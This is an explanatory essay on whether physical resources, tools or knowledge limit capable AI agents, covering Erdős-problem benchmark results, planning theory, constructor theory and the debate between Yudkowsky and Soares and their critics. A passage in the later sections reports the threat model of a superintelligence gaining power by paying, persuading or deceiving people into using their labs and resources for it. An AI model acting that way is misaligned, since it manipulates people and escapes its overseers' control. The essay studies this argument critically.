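# How Resources and Tools Limit What a Capable AI Agent Can Do

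## Tasks, resources and tools

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. Better reasoning helps it find better plans, but every plan takes time and energy to carry out, most take material, and many need a tool that the agent may not have. These requirements limit what any agent, human or artificial, can achieve. People who study AI disagree about how strict the limits are and how far a capable system could loosen them by finding or building new tools.

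Mathematics is a simple case because a proof uses up little besides computation and time. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published the results of testing five language models on 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) required each model to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies every step. A model had one attempt per problem, with at most $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI also let Astra try again outside the rules, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Astra solved five problems across all its attempts, which together cost over $220,000, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 spent on the official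 run.

Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture in problem 1 during the official run but got no credit, solely because it went over budget. The problem dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the organisers metered its spending at an older model's prices. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the disproof cost $405 at the true prices, so they left it out of the score. Because of the same pricing error, the official attempt on problem 548 spent more than $500, and it failed, while another attempt succeeded for $363. On that problem, the extra money seems to have helped by paying for more attempts rather than a longer one. On most of the list it made no difference, as 172 attempts on 56 other problems produced no solution.

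First Proof (2026), a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems, found a similar pattern in October. Astra alone solved seven of ten problems for $36, while ProofCouncil, software built around Astra, solved nine for $1,888.

The quality of the reasoner matters too. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through a single release of proofs that OpenAI produced with an unreleased model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that each solution took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of reasoning with the company's public models. A better reasoner may have needed little computation to solve problems that Astra could not solve with a lot. The comparison is loose because the average covers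 372 solved problems from all over mathematics, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI posed, and the company has not said which ones the model failed to solve.

### Definitions

A *task* is a specified change from a starting state of the world to a required end state. In the Erdős set, the starting state is a conjecture written in Lean, and the required end state is a file that the checker accepts. A *resource* is anything that an agent uses up or occupies in doing a task: material, energy, time, computation or money. The *budget* is the amount of each resource that the agent may use on a task. A *tool* is a physical object or piece of software that the agent uses to do a task and can use again. An hour on a lathe is a resource, although the lathe itself is a tool. The *reachable set* contains all the tasks an agent could complete from its present state with its budget and tools, including tools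 it could build along the way.

Astra's tools included a computer algebra system, Lean, and Mathlib, which is a library of ready-made Lean proofs. A missing tool can add a lot of work. When an OpenAI model resolved a different Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, its written proof took 18 pages. Epoch AI reports that the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relies on a deep theorem that was not in Mathlib and had to be derived from first principles. Anyone who needs the theorem again can reuse that derivation.

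Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016), in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, argued that AI research had no general account of tasks, and they sketched one for physical tasks. In their account, an agent consists of a controller, which is the AI system itself, and a body. The body is a list of the variables in the world that the controller can read and a list of those it can set. A problem consists of an initial state, goal states to reach and failure states to avoid, and it becomes a task when someone assigns it to an agent. They held that every realistic task has a deadline and an energy budget, because leaving these out means assuming that time and energy are infinite.

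Their example is a vehicle of mass 2 on a frictionless surface. It starts at rest at position 2 with 10 units of energy, can draw at most 10 units of power, and must pass position 10 in under 5 seconds with some energy left. Full power gets it there fastest, in 2.863 seconds, but uses all the energy in the first second, and the vehicle coasts the rest of the way. At 0.15 units of power, it takes 9.865 seconds and has 8.52 units of energy left. Strictly, neither run completes the task, since the first leaves no energy and the second misses the deadline.

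The same equations show how much energy a good controller can save. Holding the power constant and arriving just on time takes about 5.8 units of energy. A short burst at full power, followed by coasting, takes about 2.7, less than half as much. No controller can use less than 2.56, because covering 8 units of distance in 5 seconds requires a speed of at least 1.6 at some point, and a mass of 2 at that speed has 2.56 units of kinetic energy. This is a *physical minimum*, the least energy or material that the laws of physics allow for a task, whatever the method.

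### Four nested sets

It helps to keep four sets of tasks apart, each inside the one before.

1. What physics permits, regardless of who is acting. Constructor theory, a programme in physics that tries to state natural laws as claims about which tasks are possible, takes this set as its subject.
2. What the agent could do within its budget if it first built the right tools. This is the reachable set.
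3. What it could do with the tools it already has.
4. What it knows how to do with those tools.

A village blacksmith in 1700 could not have built a jet engine with any budget available to him, even though physics permitted one. Given a season, he might have built a water-driven hammer and used it to work plate too heavy to work by hand. With the hammer and anvil he already owned, he could make hinges, and perhaps a harder blade than any he had made before, if someone had shown him how to quench it properly.

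The smith needs almost no resources to learn about the quench, and it lets him do something new with his existing tools. Building the water hammer takes timber, iron and months of work. To get much further he would need more resources, and for the jet engine that means the output of a whole industrial economy. Knowledge matters at every stage, but he needs both the know-how and the timber to build a water hammer. Disagreements about capable AI systems are often about which of these gaps is the widest.

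### The MacGyver problem

Automated planning, the branch of AI that studies how to find sequences of actions, gives the word "reachable" an exact meaning. A planning domain Σ = (S, A, γ) has a set S of states, a set A of actions, and a transition function γ that gives the new state when the agent takes an action in a given state. Each action has preconditions, facts that must hold before the agent can take it. A planning problem adds an initial state s₀ and a goal g, the facts that must hold at the end. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it solves the problem if every fact in g holds in its final state. Γ(s₀) is the set of all states that some plan reaches from s₀. The goal is reachable if it holds in at least one state in Γ(s₀).

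*The MacGyver Test* (Sarathy and Scheutz, 2017) uses this notation to describe solvable problems that look impossible to an agent. The name comes from a 1980s television hero who got out of danger with paper clips and rubber bands. The largest domain, the universe, contains every state and action open to any agent. The world Wᵗ of an agent species t contains what that species can perceive with its sensors and do with its actuators, such as arms and grippers. An agent's subdomain Σᵗ is the part of Wᵗ that it is currently aware of. A *MacGyver problem* is one whose goal is reachable from s₀ in Wᵗ but not in Σᵗ, which means the agent could do the task with what it has but does not know how.

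In their main example, an agent must tighten a screw that sits loosely in two blocks. It has pliers, a hammer, a towel, a coin, a mug and some duct tape, but no screwdriver. The agent's action for picking up a tool has two preconditions: the tool must be available, and it must be designed for the fastener. No object within reach meets both, so no plan exists in Σᵗ. The agent has to relax the second precondition and try objects not designed for screws. The towel and the mug will probably fail, but the coin fits the slot. If the screw sits in a deep recess, the coin is too short and the agent needs another step. It knows that pliers grab fasteners, so it can try substituting "coin" for "fastener", grip the coin in the pliers, and perhaps tape the two together.

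Sarathy and Scheutz call each such change a domain extension. It can come from observation, advice or introspection. Once the agent has made enough of these extensions, it can complete the task by ordinary planning, using the coin that was there from the start and the same budget.

With finitely many states, it is decidable whether a problem is a MacGyver problem or truly impossible, because a brute-force search can check whether the goal is reachable in the world and unreachable in the subdomain. Sarathy and Scheutz also state that this decision problem is EXPSPACE-complete. This means that it can be solved with memory that grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem that can be solved within that limit. It follows that no algorithm can settle every case with memory or time that grows only polynomially.

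The printed proof needs to be corrected at the step that converts an ordinary planning problem into a MacGyver problem. That step adds a new goal state and transitions into it from every other state, which would make the new goal reachable whether or not the original problem had a solution. The argument works if the transitions start only from states that satisfy the original goal.

The difficulty in this result comes from planning in an expressive language, and improvisation adds nothing to it. Giménez and Jonsson (2011), in *The Complexity of Planning Problems With Simple Causal Graphs*, note that deciding whether any plan exists is already EXPSPACE-complete in PDDL, the language of the international planning competitions. The result also describes the worst case, and the same paper points out that many of the competition's benchmark problems belong to much easier classes. *Structure and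 Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) cites the explanation that planning programs succeed in practice because they exploit the features of particular domains. Sarathy and Scheutz (2018), in *MacGyver Problems*, conclude that an agent will necessarily need heuristics, or rules of thumb, to search for a solution. That is sensible advice for an agent that may meet any kind of problem, but the theorem does not rule out an exact and fast method for a narrower family of problems.

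The theorem also assumes a full description of both the world and the subdomain. The agent in the example is stuck because it has only its subdomain. More computation cannot supply a fact missing from both its knowledge and its reasoning, so it eventually has to pick up the coin and try it.

Carrying out a plan can also take far longer than finding it. Giménez and Jonsson proved that for one class of problems, an algorithm can quickly produce a plan even when the shortest plan is exponentially long, provided that it may use macros, which are abbreviations for sequences of steps. Macros reduce the computation needed to produce the plan, but the agent must still carry out every step. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, for example, a few lines of code describe how to move 64 discs, but making the required 2⁶⁴ − 1 moves at one per second would take over 500 billion years.

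A more serious limit for the study of tools is that the formalism defines Wᵗ by the species' sensors and actuators, which stay fixed. The agent can extend its subdomain within Wᵗ, but not Wᵗ itself. This works for the coin, and for the coin held in the pliers, because the robot's gripper could already hold pliers. *Feature Guided Search for Creative Problem Solving Through Tool Construction* (2020) continues in this direction with planning tasks in which a robot must construct the tool it needs from available objects. But an agent that builds a microscope or a furnace can perceive or do things that no member of its species could before, so under the definition it would have to count as a new species.

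A modeller can avoid this problem by including the furnace's actions in A in advance, with "the furnace exists" as a precondition. This works for machines the modeller has thought of, but an open-ended supply of machines requires function symbols, which build names for new things out of old ones ("the tool made from x and y"). The number of states can then be infinite, and *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) notes that plan existence may become only semidecidable, meaning that a search will find a plan if one exists but may run forever if none does. A finite budget removes the difficulty in principle, as long as every machine costs at least some minimum amount, because the agent can afford only a limited number of them.

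### When a tool pays for itself

Whether building a tool helps depends on the agent's resources. Suppose an agent has 7 units of iron and 10 of fuel. A bracket takes 1 iron and 3 fuel. The agent can also build a jig, a guide that holds the work in place, for 1 iron and 4 fuel. With the jig, each bracket takes 1 iron and 1 fuel.

Without the jig, the agent makes three brackets and has 1 fuel left, too little for a fourth. If it builds the jig first, it has 6 iron and 6 fuel left, which it turns into six brackets. If it starts with only 4 fuel, building the jig uses all of it, and the agent ends with no brackets when it could have made one without the jig.

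The general rule takes two lines. Let *k* be the tool's cost in some resource, *a* the cost of one item without the tool, and *b* the cost of one item with it. Then *n* items cost *an* without the tool and *k* + *bn* with it. The tool saves some of the resource when *k* + *bn* < *an*, which is to say when

*n* > *k*/(*a* − *b*),

provided that *a* is greater than *b*. For fuel, the right-hand side is 4/(3 − 1) = 2. The jig breaks even at two brackets, which cost 6 fuel either way, and saves fuel from the third bracket on.

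Each resource has its own break-even point. The jig saves no iron at all, so the unit of iron that went into it never comes back. If fuel is plentiful and iron is scarce, the agent does better without it. With 7 iron, the most brackets it can make are:

| Fuel | Without the jig | With the jig |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 18 | 6 | 6 |
| 21 | 7 | 6 |

The order of work also matters, because the jig saves fuel only on brackets made after it is built. If the agent with 10 fuel makes one bracket by hand and then builds the jig, it ends with four brackets. If it makes two by hand first, it ends with only those two, fewer than if it had never built the jig.

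Now suppose the jig works only with probability *p*, and that otherwise the agent makes the brackets by hand. The expected fuel use for *n* brackets is then *k* + *n*[*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*], and the threshold rises to *k*/(*p*(*a* − *b*)). If *p* is 1/2, the jig breaks even, on average, at four brackets instead of two. An agent that can predict whether a design will work lowers the threshold back towards two. Only a design that takes less fuel to build or saves more fuel per bracket can lower it further.

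Building the jig also rules out other tasks. If casting a small bell takes 8 fuel, the agent with 10 fuel can cast one at the start but not after building the jig, which leaves it with 6. In exchange, the agent can now make four, five or six brackets with the tools it has, which it could not do before. The reachable set in the strict sense already allowed for tools the agent could build, so at the start it contained both the bell and the six brackets, as alternatives. Building the jig removes the bell from that set and adds nothing to it.

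In general, any state an agent can reach after building a tool was already reachable before, because the agent could build the tool on the way. On a fixed budget, then, its own actions cannot enlarge the full reachable set. They can enlarge the set of tasks it can do with the tools in hand, and discovery can enlarge the set of tasks it knows how to do. The full set grows when the budget grows. Someone may give the agent more iron and fuel, or more time, in which it can run machines that gather more resources than were used to build them. How much the extra time helps depends partly on *closure*, the share of their own parts and inputs that those machines can make.

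## The view that knowledge is the real limit

People who hold that knowledge is the real limit can accept that a fixed budget determines the full reachable set, but they doubt that the budget is fixed in any way that matters. An agent that knew more might find new ore, get more brackets from each unit of iron, or make them from another material. The ores for a jet engine were already in the ground in 1700, but nobody knew how to turn them into one. On this view, the industrial economy that eventually built jet engines was itself a product of accumulated knowledge.

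The physicist David Deutsch has given the most general argument for this view, one that applies to any agent anywhere. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity, make a narrower argument about AI systems far more intelligent than people.

### Tasks, substrates and constructors

*Constructor Theory* (Deutsch, 2012) proposes a new way to state the laws of physics. Physicists usually use an initial state and laws of motion to predict what will happen. Deutsch wants them to state which changes can be brought about, which cannot, and why.

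A *substrate* is a physical system that undergoes a change. A *task* is a set of pairs that each match an input state of the substrates with an allowed output state. In the task {p → q, q → r, q → s}, a substrate that starts in state p must end in q, and one that starts in q may end in r or s. A *constructor* is anything that can cause the change and remain able to cause it again. When a factory makes ammonia (3H₂ + N₂ → 2NH₃), the hydrogen and nitrogen are the substrates, and the iron catalyst and the vessel around it act as constructors.

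Suppose a machine's battery runs flat on its hundredth run. By Deutsch's definition, the machine was not a constructor after the 99th run, because it could not do the job again and remain able to repeat it. The same reasoning applies to every earlier run, so the machine was never a constructor. The machine without its battery can still be a constructor if the task counts a charged battery as a substrate. A constructor is therefore an idealised tool that never wears out, and anything it consumes is a substrate. In the bracket example, the jig is the constructor, and the iron and fuel are substrates.

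Real machines make errors and wear out, so Deutsch calls a task *possible* if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately and durably something could perform it. *Counterfactuals in Macroscopic Quantum Physics* (2025) describes this as a sequence of ever-better machines that never has to stop at a best accuracy.

The description of a task must include every necessary input and unavoidable output, so Deutsch can make a limit on resources part of the task. His example is turning a mass *m* of hydrogen into at least a mass *M* of gold with energy of at most *E*. Relativity rules this out when *E* < (*M* − *m*)*c*², where *c* is the speed of light. Making gold that weighs one gram more than the starting hydrogen would take at least 25 gigawatt-hours, even with a perfect machine. If energy is scarce, a near-ideal constructor would fuse hydrogen to power a particle accelerator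 and turn the fusion waste into gold. If energy is plentiful, it would convert the excess into matter and make gold from that too. On a graph of *m* against *E*, one line separates the possible tasks from the impossible ones and shows the least energy physically required for each amount of hydrogen.

### Forbidden or achievable

Deutsch had already published his central argument in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). The newsletter post *Travelling at the speed of light* quotes the passage. He claims that every physical transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable given the right knowledge. Suppose there were a third kind, which no law forbade but no technology could ever achieve, whatever anyone knew. That permanent failure would be a testable regularity in nature. Deutsch holds that every regularity has an explanation, and that this one's would be a law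 of nature or a consequence of one. A law would then forbid the transformation after all, so the third kind cannot exist.

He gives knowledge this role because it outlasts the tools people make with it. In Greek legend, the Athenians kept the ship of Theseus as a monument and replaced each plank as it rotted. Over enough generations, the planks, carpenters and written plans were all replaced, and only the information about how to maintain the ship stayed the same. Marletto, who developed the theory with Deutsch, compares a bacterium with a car factory in *Formulating Science in Terms of Possible and Impossible Tasks* (2014). Both make complicated things through simple, general-purpose steps, and both need a recipe to direct those steps, which is DNA in the bacterium and the assembly sequence in the factory.

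Deutsch (2005), in *Slightly expanded version of the talk I gave at the TEDGlobal Conference*, gives the example of a cube of intergalactic space as large as the solar system. He estimates that it contains a million tons of hydrogen, enough to build a space station for a colony of scientists. Fusing the hydrogen would give the colonists heavier elements and power, and they could study the galaxies by telescope. He concludes that "the limiting factor, there and here, is not resources but knowledge." The cube does hold plenty of energy. Fusing a million tons of hydrogen into helium would release about 6 × 10²³ joules, roughly a thousand years of humanity's present energy use.

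### The argument from distance to the limits

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the claim that human brains and technology are far from what physics permits. Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* describes a world where the average IQ is 140 and the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. In a month and a half they deliver about four million bits. Scientists spend decades studying this message and the ones that follow, and work out much of the physics of the senders' universe. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein inferred only a tiny part of what he could have from his data. He grants that finite data limits what anyone can infer, but rejects the assumption that this limit must be near the human level. He compares it to a supernova's power output, which is also limited but still far too great for a flame-retardant suit to protect anyone.

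The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes a similar argument about speed. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, they note that transistors switch billions of times per second, and they put the top firing rate of neurons at about a hundred times per second. Even if each firing took a thousand transistor operations in a row, a digital mind could think 10,000 times faster than a person. They offer this as an illustration of what physics allows, not as a prediction of how much computation it would take to simulate a neuron in full.

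They treat technology the same way. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, they use living organisms, which contain working molecular-scale machinery, as a guide to what better engineers could build. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they concede that nobody can easily say which technologies a superintelligence would develop, but they think it is "an easier call" that those technologies would run close to the physical limits.

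A fast mind without hands would still need physical resources. In the story, the scientists can only exchange messages with the senders, but they gain physical means through the senders' people and laboratories. The general claim is that an agent in an industrial world does not have to start with resources of its own, because it can get people to use their existing resources on its behalf by paying, persuading or deceiving them.

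The supplement also cites the Spanish conquistadors as a group that turned modest advantages in technology and planning into dominance. Cortés took the Aztec capital with many thousands of local allies, which makes the conquest a good example of gaining power through other people. It is weaker as an example of the power of knowledge, because much of the damage came from smallpox, which the Spanish had not planned.

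The story makes the agent's position look easier than the supplement's figures do. In the story, humanity lives through half a billion years while three days pass for the senders. An agent thinking at 10,000 times human speed would get about 82 years of thought in three days, about six million times less. The senders' laboratories also quickly deliver products that work, but the author chose their speed, so the story shows only that such a route is conceivable.

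Progress towards a distant limit may also be slow. The supplement treats the time needed to invent and mature new technology as a separate question. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* warns that diminishing returns or regulation could slow AI progress long before it reaches physical limits. Fruit fly populations show that some physical things can double in number in days, but Epoch AI's *the missing half of ai futurism debates* calls this weak evidence, on its own, about how fast AI could change the physical world.

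### What "possible" leaves open

Deutsch's argument has a different kind of gap. His definition of performing a task leaves out the work of building the constructor (here, the jig) and gathering the materials for it. Turning 1 unit of iron and 1 of fuel into a bracket therefore counts as a possible task, because the jig can perform it. But an agent with 1 iron, 1 fuel and no jig cannot make the bracket by any method in the example, even with perfect drawings, because it has too little fuel to build the jig. Deutsch calls the version of a task that includes this work *pharaonic*, after the biblical pharaoh who made the Israelites find their own materials for bricks. He accepts that whether a pharaonic task is possible depends partly on local conditions.

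An ordinary task is possible only if some chain of steps, of any length, leads from naturally occurring materials to the constructor. Deutsch conjectures that a network of possible tasks is itself a possible task, and *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) still lists this among the theory's proposed laws. If he is right, the whole route from ore to jet engine is possible as long as each step is. Resource use and errors still add up, however. If each of a hundred steps works 99 per cent of the time, all of them work in only 37 per cent of attempts. Better machines could make each step more reliable, but the definition of a possible task puts no limit on the resources they would require.

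The definition also puts no limit on time. Suppose Deutsch's intergalactic cube is as wide as Neptune's orbit, about 9 billion kilometres, and has a million tons of hydrogen spread through it. A scoop 1,000 kilometres across would have to travel nearly 100,000 light years to collect one ton. He may have underestimated the hydrogen, but even with a hundred times as much, the trip would be about 1,000 light years. Someone might shorten it by inventing a much wider collector. Deutsch is relaxed about waiting, and jokes that the colony's biologists would need several hundred million years for a field trip, but an agent with a deadline could not wait that long.

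The wording of the 2011 book seems to close these gaps, because it covers transformations "in a given time with given resources". The task can then include the agent's tools, its 7 units of iron and a deadline of one week. Deutsch claims that any such task is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable given the right knowledge. But a shortage of iron now counts as a limit set by the laws of nature, since iron does not appear from nothing and 7 units cannot make eight brackets that each contain 1 unit. Someone who believes that the physical world sets the limit could accept this form of the claim without changing their view. The two sides would still disagree about how many useful tasks the agent's supplies rule out.

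The step from a regularity to a law is also open to doubt. Physicists explain many regularities by combining laws with facts about how things started. How much matter anyone could ever gather depends on the early state of the universe as well as on the laws. Deutsch hopes that principles about possible tasks will determine that early state, but nobody has yet derived it from them. In his 2012 paper, he also lists lack of wealth, alongside lack of knowledge, as something that can stop people from doing a possible task.

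Finally, "given the right knowledge" assumes that the agent already has the knowledge, and acquiring it can take more resources than any other part of the task. Typing out a known proof takes almost no effort, but Astra's search for new ones on the Erdős list used a lot of computation and mostly failed. These results partly support Deutsch, because Astra lacked proofs rather than materials for the unsolved problems, but it still needed computation to search for them.

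### The reply that knowledge brings resources

Deutsch answers that knowledge also shows an agent how to get resources. He defines an agent's *wealth* as the set of transformations it could perform without creating new knowledge. By this definition, a smith who learns to smelt a poorer ore becomes wealthier, just as he would if someone gave him iron. Deutsch argues that wealth has always consisted fundamentally of knowledge, although the capacity of fixed installations such as mines and power stations has limited it. He expects that limit almost to disappear once there are universal constructors, programmable machines that could perform any possible task. Marletto treats it as an open question whether the known laws of physics allow such a machine.

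The agent with 1 iron and 1 fuel could learn where to dig for more, sell a drawing of the jig for fuel, or discover a way to make brackets without a jig. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the second kind of option, in which the agent uses what it knows to obtain what other people have. But each option requires resources, and the agent must take the first step with what it has at the start. Deutsch himself lists matter, energy and evidence as requirements for creating knowledge, and says that survival depends on creating the relevant knowledge in time.

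Whether the reply works for a particular agent therefore depends on several facts. If current methods use a hundred times the physical minimum of some resource, better knowledge could produce much more from the same stock, but if they use twice the minimum, it can at most double the output. An agent that can work out most of what it needs by thinking will need few experiments. Otherwise it has to wait while furnaces heat and cells grow. The answer also depends on how small a set of tools can make all the others, and on how quickly those tools can gather more material and energy than it took to build them. An agent that relies on other people needs their cooperation, and their factories must be able to make what it wants.

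## The view that the physical world sets the limit

People who hold that the physical world sets the limit expect physical conditions to constrain a capable agent most of the time. They see intelligence as one input alongside data, equipment, materials and time, and they think one of the others is often scarcer. On this view, more intelligence then helps little, just as more yeast doesn't help a brewer whose vat is too small to use what she has.

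Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued for this view in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog, The Technium. François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, argued for it in his November 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. An intelligence explosion is a process in which each AI system designs a better one until machines far exceed human intelligence. In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet.

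People who hold this view make four arguments. The first is that experiments take time that thinking cannot shorten. The second is that most human ability lies in tools and institutions built up over generations. The third is that being capable is different from having power over one's surroundings. The fourth is that a new technology changes the world only as fast as organisations adopt it. The arguments about experiments and tools concern physical resources. The argument about organisations is mostly about permission and adoption, which limit what an agent is allowed to do more than what it is able to do. The argument about power involves both kinds of limit.

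### Experiments take time

"Thinkism" is Kelly's name for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. He criticizes a scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI works out protein folding in a few hours and emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later, a courier brings it proteins that assemble themselves into a machine for building better machines. Kelly accepts that such an AI is possible, perhaps before 2045, and that it would speed up science. But he says nobody could work out how cells age by reading everything written, because too much of the necessary data does not exist yet. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about particles. Simulations can run fast, but someone has to check them against real cells, which take time to grow.

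Suppose a project takes ten years, two spent thinking and eight on one-year experiments done one after another. An agent that thinks 1,000 times faster finishes the thinking in under a day, but the project still takes eight years, so it goes only 1.25 times as fast. In general, if waiting takes up a share *w* of the time and thinking becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

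1/(*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*).

However large *s* is, this never exceeds 1/*w*. Computer engineers call the rule Amdahl's law.

A capable agent could also save time by running experiments in parallel or skipping unnecessary ones. If six of the eight experiments do not depend on one another's results, six copies of the agent with six laboratories can do them all in the same year, and the project takes three years. If existing data make one of the other two unnecessary, it takes two. Running experiments in parallel requires more equipment at once, so an agent with only one laboratory gains little from extra copies. Copies also cannot shorten a chain of experiments in which each needs the result of the one before. Kelly expects research on immortality to take many generations of experiments on living organisms.

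Yudkowsky questions how many experiments an agent would need. He replied to Chollet nine days after the essay appeared, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation he co-founded, published. He accepts that every learner needs some experience, but he points out that "some" does not mean "a lot". His illustration is Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule puts the chance of heads on the next toss at

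(*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2).

Suppose the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time. Someone who knew this would predict well from the first toss, but the rule's estimate reaches roughly three-quarters within a dozen tosses and gets close to 73 per cent after a couple of hundred. A general learner can therefore soon predict almost as well as one that started with the right answer.

How long 200 observations take depends on what the agent is observing. It can toss a coin 200 times in a few minutes. If each observation is a year-long crop trial, it needs 200 years with one field, or 200 fields to finish in a year. A better reasoner cannot estimate the coin's chance of heads much more precisely from the same tosses alone. The typical error after *n* tosses is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true chance of heads. For this coin, that is about 3 percentage points after 200 tosses, and halving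 the error takes four times as many tosses.

Yudkowsky's main example from AI is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go through practice games against itself, which required only computation, and surpassed all human players in three days. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay contrasts a related program, AlphaZero, with self-driving cars. Both improved through a loop of practice, data and better software, but AlphaZero took a few hours and the cars took over two decades, because safety limited how much developers could expand each round of driving. Part of that delay came from the need for permission, since a company that did not care about crashes could have collected data sooner. The rest was physical, because a car gathers experience at the speed of traffic and gathering it faster takes more cars.

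### Ability stored in tools

Chollet calls intelligence "situational". In the passages that MIRI quotes, he describes the brain as one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and he says that a smart human raised in the jungle would be no more than a hairless ape. He compares improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more. He also argues that people with exceptionally high IQs do not solve the great outstanding problems or take over the world, as they would if brains were the limit. He concludes that our environment is the bottleneck at present, and that most human intelligence is outside our heads, in books, computers, mathematics and science.

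Narayanan and Kapoor add that modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but can change the planet's climate. They attribute this ability to knowledge, tools and technology.

But people had to think of all those tools. Yudkowsky asks why Chollet's argument does not also show that humans cannot do much more than chimpanzees, which depend on their environments too. He also doubts that we can learn much about machines from the lives of geniuses. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster, so human variation covers only a tiny part of the possible range. AlphaGo Zero reinvented Go strategy alone and then beat the best players, which no person could do. Adding more people does not always help much either. The chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of players who coordinated their moves online.

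This reply works best for tools made of information. A program can rediscover centuries of Go strategy from the rules because the strategy consists entirely of moves. A lathe also requires steel, so an agent that rediscovers every principle behind it still has to obtain and cut the steel. The comparison with chimpanzees has a similar weakness. Humans 10,000 years ago had brains much like ours, yet they did not reach the Moon until the twentieth century. Yudkowsky suggests that a more powerful mind could use the same opportunities much faster. Whether it could depends on how much of those 10,000 years people spent working things out, rather than smelting, building and growing enough food, and nobody has a good measure of that.

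### When one limit loosens, another takes over

Chollet clarified in an interview, AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, that self-improvement is real and that one can speed up any kind of problem-solving, but that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. He had argued in a 2012 essay that science has progressed linearly even though the resources spent on it have grown exponentially.

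Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet about recent science but blames bureaucracy, which he would not expect to slow a single unified agent. He rejects Chollet's wider claim that self-improving systems do not grow exponentially in practice, and cites the world economy as a counterexample. For the economy to keep growing, every input it needed had to keep up, or people had to work around the shortage. He is right that bottlenecks do not always stop exponential growth, but such growth can still be slow. An economy growing 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double.

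He also guesses at the size of the effect in AI research. If researchers thought 1,000 times faster but could do no new physics or biology experiments, he would expect progress to speed up perhaps 50 times. If their computers alone became 1,000 times faster, he would expect it to speed up at most 5 times. By Amdahl's law, a 50-fold gain means that the part of the work that did not speed up took about 2 per cent of the original time. These guesses concern a field whose experiments run on computers. In a field where waiting takes half the time, faster thinking alone could at most double the pace.

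### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" obscures the difference between capability and power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". An AI system that could run a steel mill perfectly has a capability, but it has the power to make steel only once it controls a mill, ore and fuel. In May 2026, they wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that governments could at least partly control the spread of nuclear weapons because the weapons are hard to make without enriched uranium. They see no comparable physical bottleneck for building AI.

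They also argue that an AI system should be compared with people who use AI themselves, and that the system is not more intelligent than those people in any useful sense. They make an exception for tasks like chess, where the machine's speed is decisive and a human partner adds almost nothing, but they think few real-world tasks are like this.

Yudkowsky and Soares's reply applies here too, since an agent without a steel mill or a laboratory could use someone else's. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This limit on persuasion would not protect against an agent that pays for what it needs, as in the scenario Kelly attacks, because a laboratory that fills a paid order is, as far as it knows, acting in its own interest.

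An agent that gains access to other people's tools can do more, but the total number of tools stays the same. If a city has ten laboratories and an agent gains the use of all of them, it can do ten laboratories' work, but it displaces the work they were doing before. The city as a whole can do no more until someone builds an eleventh. The physical limit therefore constrains a single agent's attempt to gain an advantage much less than it constrains the growth of a whole economy.

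### Slow institutions

The argument about adoption relies partly on the history of electricity. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites research by the economic historian Paul David, who found that electric power did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around production lines and changed how people worked. Rebuilding a factory takes materials and labour, so part of the delay was physical. Retraining workers and changing rules and habits are part of adoption, and an agent that ignores the rules can avoid some of that delay. In their May 2026 post, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can use a technology to do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it.

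### Claims that depend on the state of AI

Some older claims are now out of date. In 2017, Chollet described existing AI systems as specialised in extremely narrow tasks, such as playing Go or sorting images. Since then, general language models have learned to translate, write software and pass bar exams, and Astra has disproved a conjecture from 1931. Kelly (2017) listed five assumptions behind the expectation of superhuman AI and said there was no evidence for any of them. Two were that AI was already getting smarter at an exponential rate and that people would make it general-purpose. There is now plenty of evidence that AI can be general-purpose, and AI systems have improved quickly, although whether the growth is exponential depends on the measure.

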